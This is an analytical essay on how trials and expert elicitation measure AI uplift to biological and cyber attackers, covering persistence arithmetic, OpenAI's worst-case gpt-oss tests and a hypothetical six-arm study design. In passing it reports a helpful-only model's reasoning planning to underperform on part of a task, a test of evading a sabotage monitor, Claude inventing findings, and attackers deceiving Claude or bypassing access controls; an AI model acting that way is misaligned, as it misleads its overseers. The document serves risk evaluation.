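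If the gap narrowed in this way, novices could do more and skilled attackers could still do as much as before, so the overall danger would be greater. A trial might then give a more accurate picture of what attackers can do.

Autonomy can also widen the gap, because it lets people produce many attempts cheaply. Suppose that each agentic run has a 20% chance of producing a workable plan, and that a user makes ten independent runs. The chance that at least one is workable is

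1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

Someone who can recognize a workable plan will therefore get one 89% of the time, while someone who can't tell the plans apart and chooses at random will get one 20% of the time. If a better model succeeds on 90% of runs, the first user succeeds almost every time and the second succeeds 90% of the time. The advantage of knowing the subject is very large when the model is unreliable and shrinks as the model improves.

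A proposal by Esvelt relies on the same difference. He suggested that developers could have AI models hold a huge number of conversations with a new model, exploring every line of questioning they can think of. Other models, which biologists had trained to recognize a particular secret threat, would then search the transcripts for it. The exhaustive questioning would replace the prompting skill that Esvelt used on Sonnet, but the method would work only because the biologists had already taught the second group of models what to look for. An attacker could copy the questioning and still not recognize the important answer.

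Users who can score a model's attempts and pay for longer runs have a further advantage. Anthropic tested this on predicting and improving a measured property of RNA sequences. It gave models eight earlier attempts by Mythos Preview, along with their scores, and asked them to do better. The models also got 24 hours instead of two, and twice as much text to work with. Mythos 5 improved on every measure but one, and Mythos 5.1 improved on all of them. Since Anthropic changed the examples and the resources together, we can't tell which helped more.

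Even automated tests may use too few resources to show what a persistent user could get. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed with Anthropic that the model probably falls short of the company's higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons. But it suspected poor elicitation on the standard version of the RNA task. The models' text budget would cost about $50 at Fable 5.1's listed price, while the human experts they were compared with had two to three hours of highly paid time. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the resources. They wanted Anthropic to raise the models' budget or show how scores change as it grows.

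The best evidence that a model's autonomy can replace an operator's skill comes from computer security. In its own tests, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could by itself discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Largely because of this, the company offered the model only to selected partners, for defensive work.

Computer security suits autonomous models partly because they can check whether an attempt has worked. Anthropic had no comparable check for the biological designs in its Mythos 5 tests, so it relied on experts' opinions of whether they would work. When only a laboratory experiment or an expert can show that a plan is wrong, an autonomous model may continue with it for a long time, and a user who can spot the mistake early keeps an advantage. Autonomy will therefore probably narrow the gap sooner in hacking, and in biological work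 that a computer can score, than in laboratory work or open-ended planning.

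## Do the other differences between recruits and attackers raise or lower the risk?

Attackers can differ from a trial's recruits in their motives, resources and constraints, as well as in their skill with models and knowledge of the field. Some of these other differences make an attacker more likely to succeed than a recruit with the same model, and some make an attacker less likely to. The table uses the Cambridge laboratory trial as the example.

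| Difference | Recruits in the Cambridge trial | Who has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to 156 hours, with no study at home | Attacker |
| Motivation | Hourly pay and a bonus | Attacker |
| Teamwork | Worked alone, with no outside help | Attacker |
| Money | Could use only what the laboratory stocked | Attacker, if well funded |
| Choice of route | Five fixed tasks | Attacker |
| Secrecy | Had nothing to hide | Recruit |
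| Model safeguards | Filters switched off | Recruit |
| Materials and laboratory | Supplied by the researchers | Recruit |
| Feedback | Clear goals, and DNA test results within a day | Recruit |

The last column refers to attained capability. Uplift can fall even as capability rises, since money and colleagues also help an attacker who has no model.

### The attacker's advantages

A full-time attacker would work the recruits' 156 hours in four weeks. Hong and colleagues also barred recruits from studying the tasks outside the sessions, whereas an attacker can spend evenings practising with models. A researcher at an AI company, interviewed by Paskov and colleagues, expected little uplift in someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it. An attacker can also wait for better models. Righetti recalled for METR that four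 new frontier models came out during the trial. The recruits got access to two of them, one only in the final week.

Attackers presumably want to succeed more than recruits do. Poor attendance does not explain the Cambridge recruits' weak result, though, because they attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average. Motivation probably matters more after repeated failure. A recruit paid by the hour can keep attending without trying very hard, while an attacker who still cares about the goal will look for another way to reach it.

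The recruits worked alone. The researchers blocked email and messaging, and let them read online forums but not post. An attacker may have partners who can cover one another's gaps. If a project needs three skills, and each person has an independent 30% chance of having each skill, one person has all three 2.7% of the time, while a team of three covers them all 28% of the time. But a model can fill gaps too, so it may help someone working alone more than a team that already has the skills. A larger team also has more people who could give the plan away.

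Money can pay for equipment, staff and computation. It helps attackers most when they lack these, and less when their problem is poor judgment.

A trial also has to fix the route in advance. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees said that researchers must restrict the pathways to study anything at all, and warned that finding no uplift on one pathway doesn't rule it out on the others. A recruit who got stuck on a task in Cambridge couldn't swap it for an easier one. An attacker can, and may even give up on biology. The Aum Shinrikyo cult failed with biological weapons and then killed people with chemical ones. A group like that would fail a biology trial but still be dangerous. However, being able to choose a route only helps an attacker who can tell which one is easier, and a novice often can't.

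### The recruit's advantages

Secrecy slows attackers and limits the help they can get. *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study of the cult by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, drew on interviews with key members, some of them in prison. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* summarizes what the study revealed about the biological program. The cult avoided established suppliers for fear that investigators could trace its purchases. When police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in 1990, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. Recruits in a trial don't have to dismantle their work for fear of a raid. But recruits in the Cambridge trial could not ask anyone for advice, which reproduced one effect of secrecy.

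Model safeguards put attackers at a disadvantage, but they probably hinder novices more than trained researchers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases of possible biological misuse that it found between December 2025 and August 2026. In two of them, its filters protected the intended material. In two others, researchers redesigned toxins with little obstruction. Anthropic had built the filters to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and it can't reliably tell what a user intends in advanced research that could lead to either a drug or a poison. Some users also got around the company's access controls by going through resellers, or turned to another model when one refused.

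An attacker also has to obtain materials and a laboratory, which the researchers supplied in Cambridge. The whole trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR. An attacker would not need to run a study of 153 people, but few lone attackers could match the facilities. With these supplied, 5.2% of the AI arm completed the core tasks. If an attacker had a one in four chance of obtaining the materials and laboratory, the overall chance of success would fall to 1.3%. This lowers the estimate of risk, but its effect on uplift is less clear, because the trial didn't test whether a model helps more or less with setting up a laboratory than with the work inside one.

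The recruits' most underrated advantage may be the feedback they got. They knew exactly what counted as success, and they could send off DNA samples and learn within a day whether they had made the right thing. Aum Shinrikyo began mass production without evidence that it had a harmful agent. It also released material after its own tests had shown no effect, so part of the problem was that it was unwilling to act on the feedback it had.

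### What an average can hide

Trials report averages, but Paskov and colleagues point out that decisions about safety often depend on rare or hostile users. One model might raise everyone's chance of success by one percentage point, while another raises it by 50 points for 2% of people and does nothing for the rest. The average uplift is one point for both. That average is the right figure for either model if attackers are a random sample of the population, but if they all come from the 2%, the second model adds 50 times as much risk as the first.

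A trial the size of the Cambridge one would probably miss the second model's effect. With 77 people in the AI arm, there is a 21% chance that none is in the 2%. Even when some are, the model would add less than one success on average, which is too small a difference to notice.

A complete lack of successes is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance that all *n* participants fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with no successes, known as a 95% upper bound:

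p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

None of the ten biologists who planned a catastrophic scenario with Claude Mythos Preview produced a plan without critical shortcomings. Even if a quarter of such biologists could produce one, we would see no successes among ten at least one time in 20. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore 26%. With no successes among 77 participants, the bound would be 3.8%. Four of the 77 people in Cambridge succeeded, which gives an upper bound of 11.5%.

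These bounds account only for chance in who took part, and they apply to people like the participants working under the trial's conditions. Recruiting 1,000 more undergraduates would make the bound much tighter but would provide no more evidence about a government laboratory.

### Does persistence change the answer?

A small chance of success on one attempt can become a large one over many. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts is

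1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

This calculation makes a low success rate in a trial look alarming because it treats one person's attempts as independent, which they rarely are. Whatever caused the first failure is likely to cause the next. Many of the Cambridge recruits who failed at cloning were working from plans that could not have succeeded, even if repeated 20 times. But people can learn from their mistakes, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. The table shows four situations in which 5% of people succeed on the first attempt.

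| Why only 5% succeed at first | Chance of success within 20 attempts |
|---|---|
| 5% of people always succeed and the rest never do | 5% |
| Half of people have a 10% chance each time and the rest have none | 44% |
| Everyone has an independent 5% chance each time | 64% |
| Everyone starts at 5% and gains one percentage point after each failure | 96% |

We can't determine which row applies from a first-attempt success rate. People move toward the last row when they get good feedback, and they stay in the first when they hold a mistaken belief that nobody corrects.

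Some trials already include persistence. The Cambridge recruits could try each task as often as they liked, so 5.2% is the share who succeeded within eight weeks. Treating that figure as the chance of success per attempt would count the recruits' persistence twice. To apply the formula properly, we would have to imagine someone going through the whole trial 20 times, which would take about three years. Aum Shinrikyo pursued biological weapons on and off for about that long, from 1990 to 1993, and apparently harmed nobody with them.

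Persistence also helps people without a model, so it can raise or lower uplift. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success without the model and 7% with it, the uplift is 2 percentage points on the first attempt. Over 20 attempts, the chances of success are 64% and 77%, an uplift of about 12 points. Over 100 attempts, both chances exceed 99%, so there is almost no uplift in eventual success. The model still saves time, because the average number of attempts needed falls from 20 to about 14.

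An attacker risks getting caught with each attempt, while a recruit can fail any number of times without attracting police attention. If every failed attempt carries a 5% risk of discovery that ends the project, the attacker's chance of success within 20 attempts falls from 64% to 45%, and further attempts can raise it only to 51%.

### Do attackers resemble a trial's best performers?

The best scores in a trial are partly luck, and they don't show how much the model helped. That limits what they can add to a low average, even though a determined attacker might be more like the best participants. In the Cambridge trial, five people in the control arm completed the core tasks without a model, compared with four in the AI arm. The top performers in the AI arm might therefore have succeeded without the model.

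Aum Shinrikyo doesn't fit either description well. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, and it was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological program had studied veterinary medicine and done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a doctor. The cult had far more money, staff and persistence than any recruit, but its work was poor. Its biologist had little hands-on experience with bacteria, and its leaders quickly lost interest in technical problems and pursued weapons out of science fiction. Bleek thinks that the cult's failure had as much to do with bungling as with the difficulty of the task, and that a later group might be less inept.

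A model might have supplied some of the knowledge that Aum Shinrikyo lacked, or produced a correct reading of its test results, which meant the product didn't work. But the group went ahead after its own tests failed, so its members might not have believed the model's output either.

The more attackers there are, the more closely the best of them will resemble a trial's best performers. If attackers were random draws from the population that a trial samples, the best of *N* attackers would on average rank at the N / (N + 1) point of that population. The best of two would be at about the 67th percentile, and the best of 99 at the 99th. Bleek counts only two known attempts by non-state groups or individuals to make biological weapons and spread them through the air: Aum Shinrikyo's and the American anthrax letters of 2001. With so few attackers, even the best may not be exceptional, so a trial's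 average is a reasonable starting point. In computer crime, thousands of people try, so someone will be near the top of any distribution, and that person can do a large share of the damage.

Attackers are not a random sample. The suspect in the anthrax case, one of the two cases, was a senior scientist at the extreme top of the range of expertise. We can't predict from two cases what the next attacker will be like, and more people may attempt an attack if models make biology look easier.

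### What documented misuse shows

Computer crime provides a check on these arguments, because companies and governments now have many records of attackers using AI. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the most detailed early case. In September 2025, the company detected a well-funded group using its Claude Code agent to target about 30 organizations. It believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps.

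This group had nearly all the advantages in the table. It had money, a professional team and a choice of targets, and it had built software that let the model work for hours with only minutes of human attention. An uplift trial that gives recruits only a chat window would not have measured what that setup could do. Attacks on separate organizations are also closer to independent attempts than one person's repeated experiments, and a spy needs only a few of them to succeed.

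The attackers also had disadvantages. They had to deceive Claude before it would cooperate, and only a handful of the 30 attempted intrusions succeeded. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so people had to check its results. The campaign was eventually detected because it went on so long. Anthropic didn't estimate how many intrusions the same group would have managed without AI, so the case shows that the group was highly capable with AI, but not how much of that capability was uplift.

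Technical skill may matter less in such attacks than we would expect. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and gave each a risk score that combined the threat the user posed, the help the model gave and the possible harm. The user's technical sophistication correlated at only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques a user tried was an equally weak guide to risk. The espionage group got the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, but several low-risk users tried more. The group stood out for how it had organized the AI to carry out a whole operation.

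The same data show how an average can hide a higher-scoring minority. Only 54 of the 832 users used a model to help them move between computers inside a network they had broken into. Their mean risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all users, and no other behavior distinguished high scorers so well. But the scores measure how much an account worried Anthropic, not whether its attacks worked. The sample also leaves out users the company didn't catch, who may have been more skilled.

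Within a year, others were working in much the same way as the espionage group. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described individuals who each sustained campaigns against many victims, which would have taken a team of skilled people a year earlier. Free software now reproduces much of what the espionage group had to build. AI therefore seems to have reduced the advantage that teams and money give in hacking, so a lone recruit with the same software is a better stand-in for a serious attacker than before. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show what a typical criminal achieves.

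The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on a broader set of attacks in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026). Since September, it had seen a marked rise in attacks by people using AI agents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The agents worked faster than human attackers, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. They were also noisy and easy to detect, and ordinary security measures would have prevented nearly everything the agency saw.

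A model that makes an attack cheaper provides uplift even if the attacker could have carried it out before. Halving the cost of an attempt lets someone with a fixed budget make 40 attempts instead of 20. If each attempt still has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success rises from 64% to 87%. A trial that gives both arms one task and a generous deadline would find no difference in success rates and miss this effect. Trials can detect part of it if they also record time and the number of attempts, as Hong and colleagues did.

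The finding that AI brought nothing new may already be out of date. A week later, the agency warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models had changed the risk calculation for every organization.

There is no comparable record of attacks for biology. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to state institutions in adversary countries, it found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could have had military uses. Anthropic did not conclude from its biology cases that an attack with Claude's help was imminent. But the cases do suggest that the people to worry about include trained researchers with institutional support, who already have a laboratory and are hindered least by the filters. Compared with these researchers, recruits lose most of the advantages listed in the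 table.

For anyone else, persistence helps less in biology than in hacking. Besides the poorer feedback, each biological attempt takes days or weeks and uses materials that are hard to replace, while a hacker can make thousands of attempts cheaply. The Cambridge recruits avoided many of these difficulties, so the trial probably overstates a lone novice's chance of success, even if an attacker would have more time and try harder.

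## Can expert elicitation show the most an attacker could get?

A developer can ask experts to get as much as possible from a model, instead of recruiting people who resemble attackers. If no attacker could do better than these experts, their result is an upper bound on what attackers could achieve. A result below the dangerous level would then show that none of those attackers could reach that level with the model.

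*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, explains when this reasoning works. It distinguishes two kinds of elicitation. *Human-bounding elicitation* aims to find the most that a person could get from a model by prompting it, building software around it or training it further. *Generalization-bounding elicitation* aims to find the worst that the model itself might do when deployed, for example if it had deliberately done badly in testing. Human-bounding elicitation is the relevant kind here because malicious users are people.

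The method relies on a substitution. Testers take the attackers' place, and if they are at least as dangerous as the people they replace, then

S(attacker, model, attacker's use) ≤ S(testers, model, testers' use)

Redwood Research thinks it is fairly simple to judge whether this holds as long as the model and the tools around it stay fixed, because that only requires comparing labor and skills. Its example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might misuse the model and are probably each more skilled. The team can't match everyone in the world who works on open models, but it can read whatever those people publish, just as the terrorists can.

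The number of people trying matters even when skill is equal. If five testers and 20 attackers are equally able and each makes one independent attempt, an attacker will get the best result 80% of the time (20 in 25). With 100 testers, that falls to 17% (20 in 120). Real test teams are often small. The outside reviewers of Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 thought the human evaluations might have involved fewer than ten experts.

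The inequality limits attained capability. To limit uplift, we have to subtract what the attacker could do alone:

attacker's uplift ≤ testers' score − attacker's score without the model

If the testers score 60 with the model and an attacker would score 40 without it, the attacker's uplift is at most 20 points. The testers' own uplift doesn't limit the attacker's. If the testers would have scored 55 without the model, they gained only 5 points, but the attacker could still gain 20.

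### What has to be true

The argument has four premises, and each can fail.

| Premise | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Testers know the field and the model at least as well as attackers do | An attacker has rare knowledge or finds a better way to use the model |
| Effort | Testers spend at least as much time, money and computation | Testers have two days and an attacker has two years |
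| Access | Testers have a version of the model, and tools, at least as good as the attackers' | The testers' version still holds back on harmful tasks |
| Task | Results on the test carry over to a real attack | The test covers one route and the attacker takes another |

Testers who fall short on one premise can make up for it with an advantage on another. Testers with a helpful-only model may get more in a week than an attacker who spends a month trying to get past the public version's safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, think that testers can probably outperform amateurs but may not match states, whose abilities are mostly secret.

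They also point out that testers' special access is an advantage only while attackers can't get the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run and modify it. Anthropic wrote that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unprotected biological capabilities, for instance by stealing the weights. The company didn't think such states were prioritizing this.

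Barnett and Thiergart worry less about sophisticated attackers while models don't significantly exceed human ability, because states may have little reason to work hard at eliciting a model that is no better than their own specialists. This argument is less reassuring now than it was in 2024, because Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 matched the top performers in the US labor market on a task that involved predicting and designing RNA sequences.

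### What maximal elicitation involves

For thorough elicitation, testers usually give a helpful-only model tools such as web search and a programming environment, then study its failures and revise their prompts. They run the model many times and keep the best result, or have several copies criticize one another's work. They may also let it use more computation or train it further on similar tasks.

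The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes many of these techniques. The institute, a government body that tests AI models, cites research in which such techniques improved a model's performance as much as training it with five to twenty times the computation would have.

Barnett and Thiergart give an example from computer security. In one benchmark's original tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws of a common type. When other researchers built better software around the same model, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts, so the original 5% was far below the upper bound.

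Testers can't easily tell in advance which elicitation technique will work best. *The Elicitation Game* tested models with deliberately hidden abilities and found that further training can reveal abilities that prompting misses. But when Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could complete a sabotage task without a monitoring system noticing, an automated search for a better prompt raised its success rate from near zero to 9.2%, and further training helped less.

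People outside the usual test teams may also find better methods. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, describe two hacking competitions they opened to teams entering AI systems. AI teams placed in the top 5% of 400 teams in one and the top 10% of 8,000 in the other, for a total of only $7,500 in prize money. They suggest offering such prizes alongside in-house testing, because some earlier evaluations had "dramatically underestimated" what AI could do.

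### OpenAI's worst-case test

Upper bounds matter most for open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights, and the developer then can't filter the model's answers, stop people from training it further or withdraw it. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) reports the results.

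They imagined an attacker who was skilled in machine learning, could collect specialist data and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they trained away the model's refusals. They then used OpenAI's best internal methods to train one version on biology problems, giving it a web browser, and another on hacking challenges, giving it a command line.

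The biology version beat OpenAI's o3 model by one point on one of OpenAI's own four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests by SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. It still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had built training data for that skill.

In hacking, further training barely helped. No version beat o3, and neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. None of the several other techniques the researchers tried added more than four percentage points.

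OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell below its "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded the specially trained versions didn't reach High either.

The researchers gave o3 no special training for these tests, so the differences in treatment mostly favored gpt-oss. If gpt-oss still scored lower than o3, it was probably the weaker model. But the comparison doesn't show how dangerous o3 could become with the same treatment.

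The test was strong on skill and access, since few attackers know more about training OpenAI's models than OpenAI does. It was weaker on effort. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and incomplete and that they used only simple tools. They also didn't try teaching the model the biology that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. A similar OpenAI model trained on about twice as much biology did no better on biology tests, which gave them some evidence that this approach wouldn't quickly help an attacker.

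Many more attempts might also have changed the hacking result. The researchers extended the trend in their data and estimated that the model would solve 75% of professional-level challenges with 367 tries at each. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one breaking into a live network would risk detection each time.

OpenAI asked METR to review the method before the release. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine, including at least part of each of the six that METR considered most urgent. But METR could propose only changes that OpenAI could make in 14 business days, and it wasn't asked about attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. For example, a biology start-up might retrain the model extensively for its own purposes and publish the new weights. An attacker could then start from a much better model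 than OpenAI's researchers did.

OpenAI also hasn't published the scores that would count as High. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but didn't share them. Outsiders therefore can't check how far below the threshold the model scored. If it fell only slightly short, an attacker with better tools might be able to push it over.

### Helpful-only models that still hold back

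Using a helpful-only model reduces the problem of refusals but doesn't remove it completely. Anthropic had an earlier model search 2,440 transcripts from tests of Mythos 5 for signs of refusal or deliberate underperformance. Of these transcripts, 1,700 came from the helpful-only version's attempts at automated biology tests.

Researchers then read the nine most suspicious transcripts. In two, the helpful-only model's reasoning included a plan not to try its hardest at part of a harmful task. In six others, it considered refusing but went ahead. Anthropic thought this had little effect on its conclusions, partly because the answers seemed no worse and partly because several of its most important tests used harmless tasks. However, this kind of search can find only reluctance that appears in the text.

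Anthropic suspected that some weaknesses its red-teamers found in Mythos 5.1, such as overoptimistic plans and figures that turned out to be guesses, were somewhat worse in the helpful-only version than in the released model. It said this modestly reduced its confidence in its assessment. If the suspicion is right, an attacker who got past the released model's safeguards would have a better assistant than the testers had.

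The testers' software can also fall short. Anthropic expected a better setup to prevent some of Mythos 5's errors, so an attacker who built one would have an advantage over the testers, whose results were supposed to set the upper bound.

### How much computation is enough?

The outside reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 tests suspected that $50 of tokens was too little for the RNA task. They valued an expert's time at $150 to $250 an hour, so the two to three hours each human participant could spend would cost $300 to $750.

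Even with its smaller budget, one of the model's eight attempts predicted the sequences' properties better than the best of 57 human participants. If the model was short of computation, it would have done even better with enough.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a larger token budget helps on other tasks. The researchers, most of them at the AI Security Institute, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. The models could keep working and submit new answers until they ran out of tokens or started repeating themselves. The table shows the average gain over the usual budget.

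| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

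The small gains on the two programming benchmarks are unsurprising, because evaluators already allow large budgets there. The HealthBench result is more informative, because the models had over 600 times the usual budget and hardly improved, so more computation doesn't always help. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise, since the researchers used only 12 problems and the gain amounts to between one and two of them. None of these benchmarks resembles the RNA task closely enough to show what Mythos 5.1 would have gained.

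McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually make better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving fairly early, while the later ones generally kept going. A test that uses the same budget for every model may therefore understate the ability of each new model by more than the last. Even very large budgets may not show the limit of what a model can do. On a set of 71 hacking challenges, all ten models the institute tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

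Testers can partly deal with this by plotting the score against the amount of computation used. If the curve has flattened, more of the same kind of computation probably won't help an attacker much. But this holds only for the setup tested. GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71% came from better software, and running the original setup for longer might never have revealed it.

### A model's own score is not a ceiling

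Even perfect elicitation of a standalone model wouldn't show the most a person could do with it. A person can add knowledge the model lacks, reject its bad ideas and combine the best parts of several answers.

Modest corrections can make a large difference on a long task. Suppose a plan has ten steps, all of which must be right, and a model has an independent 80% chance of getting each one right. The whole plan will then be right 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If a person catches and fixes half of the model's mistakes, the chance for each step rises to 90%, and the chance for the whole plan rises to 35% (0.9¹⁰).

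OpenAI's worst-case study measured only what its models could do without a person's help. This matters less for a threshold about novices, who would catch few of the model's mistakes, than for one about trained biologists. To set an upper bound on what a biologist could achieve with the model, testers would have to have biologists who are at least as skilled work with it.

### Why an upper bound expires

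An upper bound depends on the methods that testers had at the time. It may prove too low if someone later publishes better software for running models, a better training technique or a useful dataset. A permanent bound would require testers who match "the entirety of the ML research community", and Redwood Research doubts that a developer could assemble such a group.

Cheaper computing can also make an upper bound too low, even if nobody invents anything. On FrontierMath, a tenfold larger budget added about 12 points on average. If computing became 90% cheaper, an attacker could afford that larger budget for the same money, and the original test would understate what the attacker could get.

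Redwood Research suggests that a developer either forecast how much elicitation will improve and allow for it in advance, or repeat the test as methods improve. Repeating the test works well for a model that stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can add safeguards or restrict access if a later test shows greater risk. OpenAI could repeat its test on gpt-oss and find that the old bound no longer held, but it couldn't take back copies people had already downloaded. An open-weight model therefore needs a much larger safety margin at release.

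### Crediting the model with the testers' knowledge

Expert elicitation can also overstate what an attacker would get. Testers who know the right answer may guide the model toward it without meaning to, as Esvelt may have done with his questions about mirror bacteria. Even telling the model whether its answer is right can help a great deal.

McFadyen and colleagues measured this by letting models submit answers repeatedly. After each submission, the model received either feedback on whether its answer was right or only confirmation that the answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. The published figures imply that the models answered about 24% of the questions correctly on their first try in both conditions, then reached about 50% with feedback and 33% without.

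Even the 33% is generous, because the researchers counted a question as solved if any of a model's submissions was right. A user who didn't know the answer would have to choose among the submissions. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. A small pilot suggested that having another model choose the best answer could recover much of that loss on some benchmarks, so a user may not always need to know the subject to benefit from many attempts.

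Whether such a test is fair depends on what the attacker could check. Hackers usually get quick feedback, so it is reasonable to give a model the same feedback in a hacking test. But giving a model instant, accurate feedback on a biology question assumes the attacker has knowledge that few would have.

Further training can have a similar effect. Wallace and colleagues note that a novice probably couldn't have assembled some of their biology data. They also added training data that closely resembled the protocol test, as METR had recommended. Such training is sensible when the aim is the highest possible score, but it can improve a model's test score more than its usefulness in a laboratory.

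This kind of error is harmless when the result still falls below the dangerous level. If OpenAI's researchers couldn't reach the High threshold with expert data and practice on similar problems, a novice with neither was even less likely to reach it with the methods of the time. The error matters when testers reach the dangerous level, because part of their success may come from their own skill rather than the model. For example, specialists produced largely feasible scenarios with Mythos Preview, but that isn't good evidence that a less expert attacker could do the same.

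## How could one study measure both?

The Cambridge trial could not show how much of its weak result was due to benchmarks exaggerating models' usefulness to novices and how much was due to novices using the models badly. Hong and colleagues called separating the two "a key challenge for future evaluation design". A trial that only compares recruits with and without a model can't separate them, because nobody in the trial uses the model well. Adding people who use the model well would let one study estimate realized uplift and get closer to estimating available uplift.

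The six-arm design below is one way to measure both. Most of its parts have already been used separately. OpenAI included control groups for both students and PhD biologists. Anthropic has given the same task to biologists and to Mythos Preview by itself, and has paired biologists with AI experts for planning exercises. The full design, including all of its numbers, is an illustration that nobody has published as a proposal or run.

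### Six arms and one invented result

Everyone attempts the same task. The researchers randomly assign novices to three arms and experts to two, and run the model alone as the sixth arm. An *operator* is skilled at getting good work out of the model but has no training in the field. People with the model also have the internet.

The scores in the table are invented and run from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20 in each arm. Suppose a plan scoring 70 or more would be dangerous. The figures in the last column are based on a bell curve, which fits only roughly near the bottom of the scale.

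| Arm | Mean score | Share scoring 70 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits with the internet | 20 | 0.6% |
| Recruits with the model | 32 | 3% |
| Recruits with the model and an operator | 50 | 16% |
| Experts with the internet | 50 | 16% |
| Experts with the model and an operator | 72 | 54% |
| Model alone | 45 | 11% |

Three subtractions give the main results:

realized uplift = recruits with the model − recruits with the internet = 32 − 20 = 12

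operator's contribution = recruits with the model and an operator − recruits with the model = 50 − 32 = 18

experts' uplift = experts with the model and an operator − experts with the internet = 72 − 50 = 22

An ordinary trial would measure only the 12 points. The operator added 18 more, so the recruits got less than half of the available help. Their elicitation gap is at least 18 points, since a better operator might have got more. If the model could not have helped much more with this task, the operator would have added close to zero points.

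Experts with the model reach a capability of 72, just above the danger line. If the study had no arm of experts with only the internet, we wouldn't know that experts reach 50 without the model, and might attribute all 72 points to it.

The model alone scores 45, so recruits could have gained 13 points by handing in its work unchanged. Recruits with an operator score 50, so the recruit and operator together add 5 points to what the model achieves alone.

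In this example the ordinary trial understates the experts' uplift by 10 points (22 − 12). The arms also show where the 10 points come from. Poor use of the model hid 18 points of the recruits' possible gain. But with an operator the recruits gained 30 points and the experts only 22, because the experts had less to learn, and that takes 8 points off:

10 = 18 + (22 − 30)

These are the two parts of the gap between available and realized uplift, with an operator standing in for the best possible use.

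The design has no arm for experts who use the model without an operator, so the experts' 22 points mix the model's help with the operator's. A seventh arm would separate the two. It would also show what the AI experts contributed in Anthropic's pairing exercises, where every team had one. But it would need more experts, who are the hardest participants to find.

### The cost in participants

The number of people needed in each arm depends on how much scores vary and how small a difference the study has to detect:

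people per arm ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a standard deviation of 20 points and a difference of 10, the formula gives 63, and a small correction for estimating the standard deviation from the data makes it 64. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the required number.

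| Difference to detect | People per arm |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 17 |
| 10 points | 64 |
| 5 points | about 250 |

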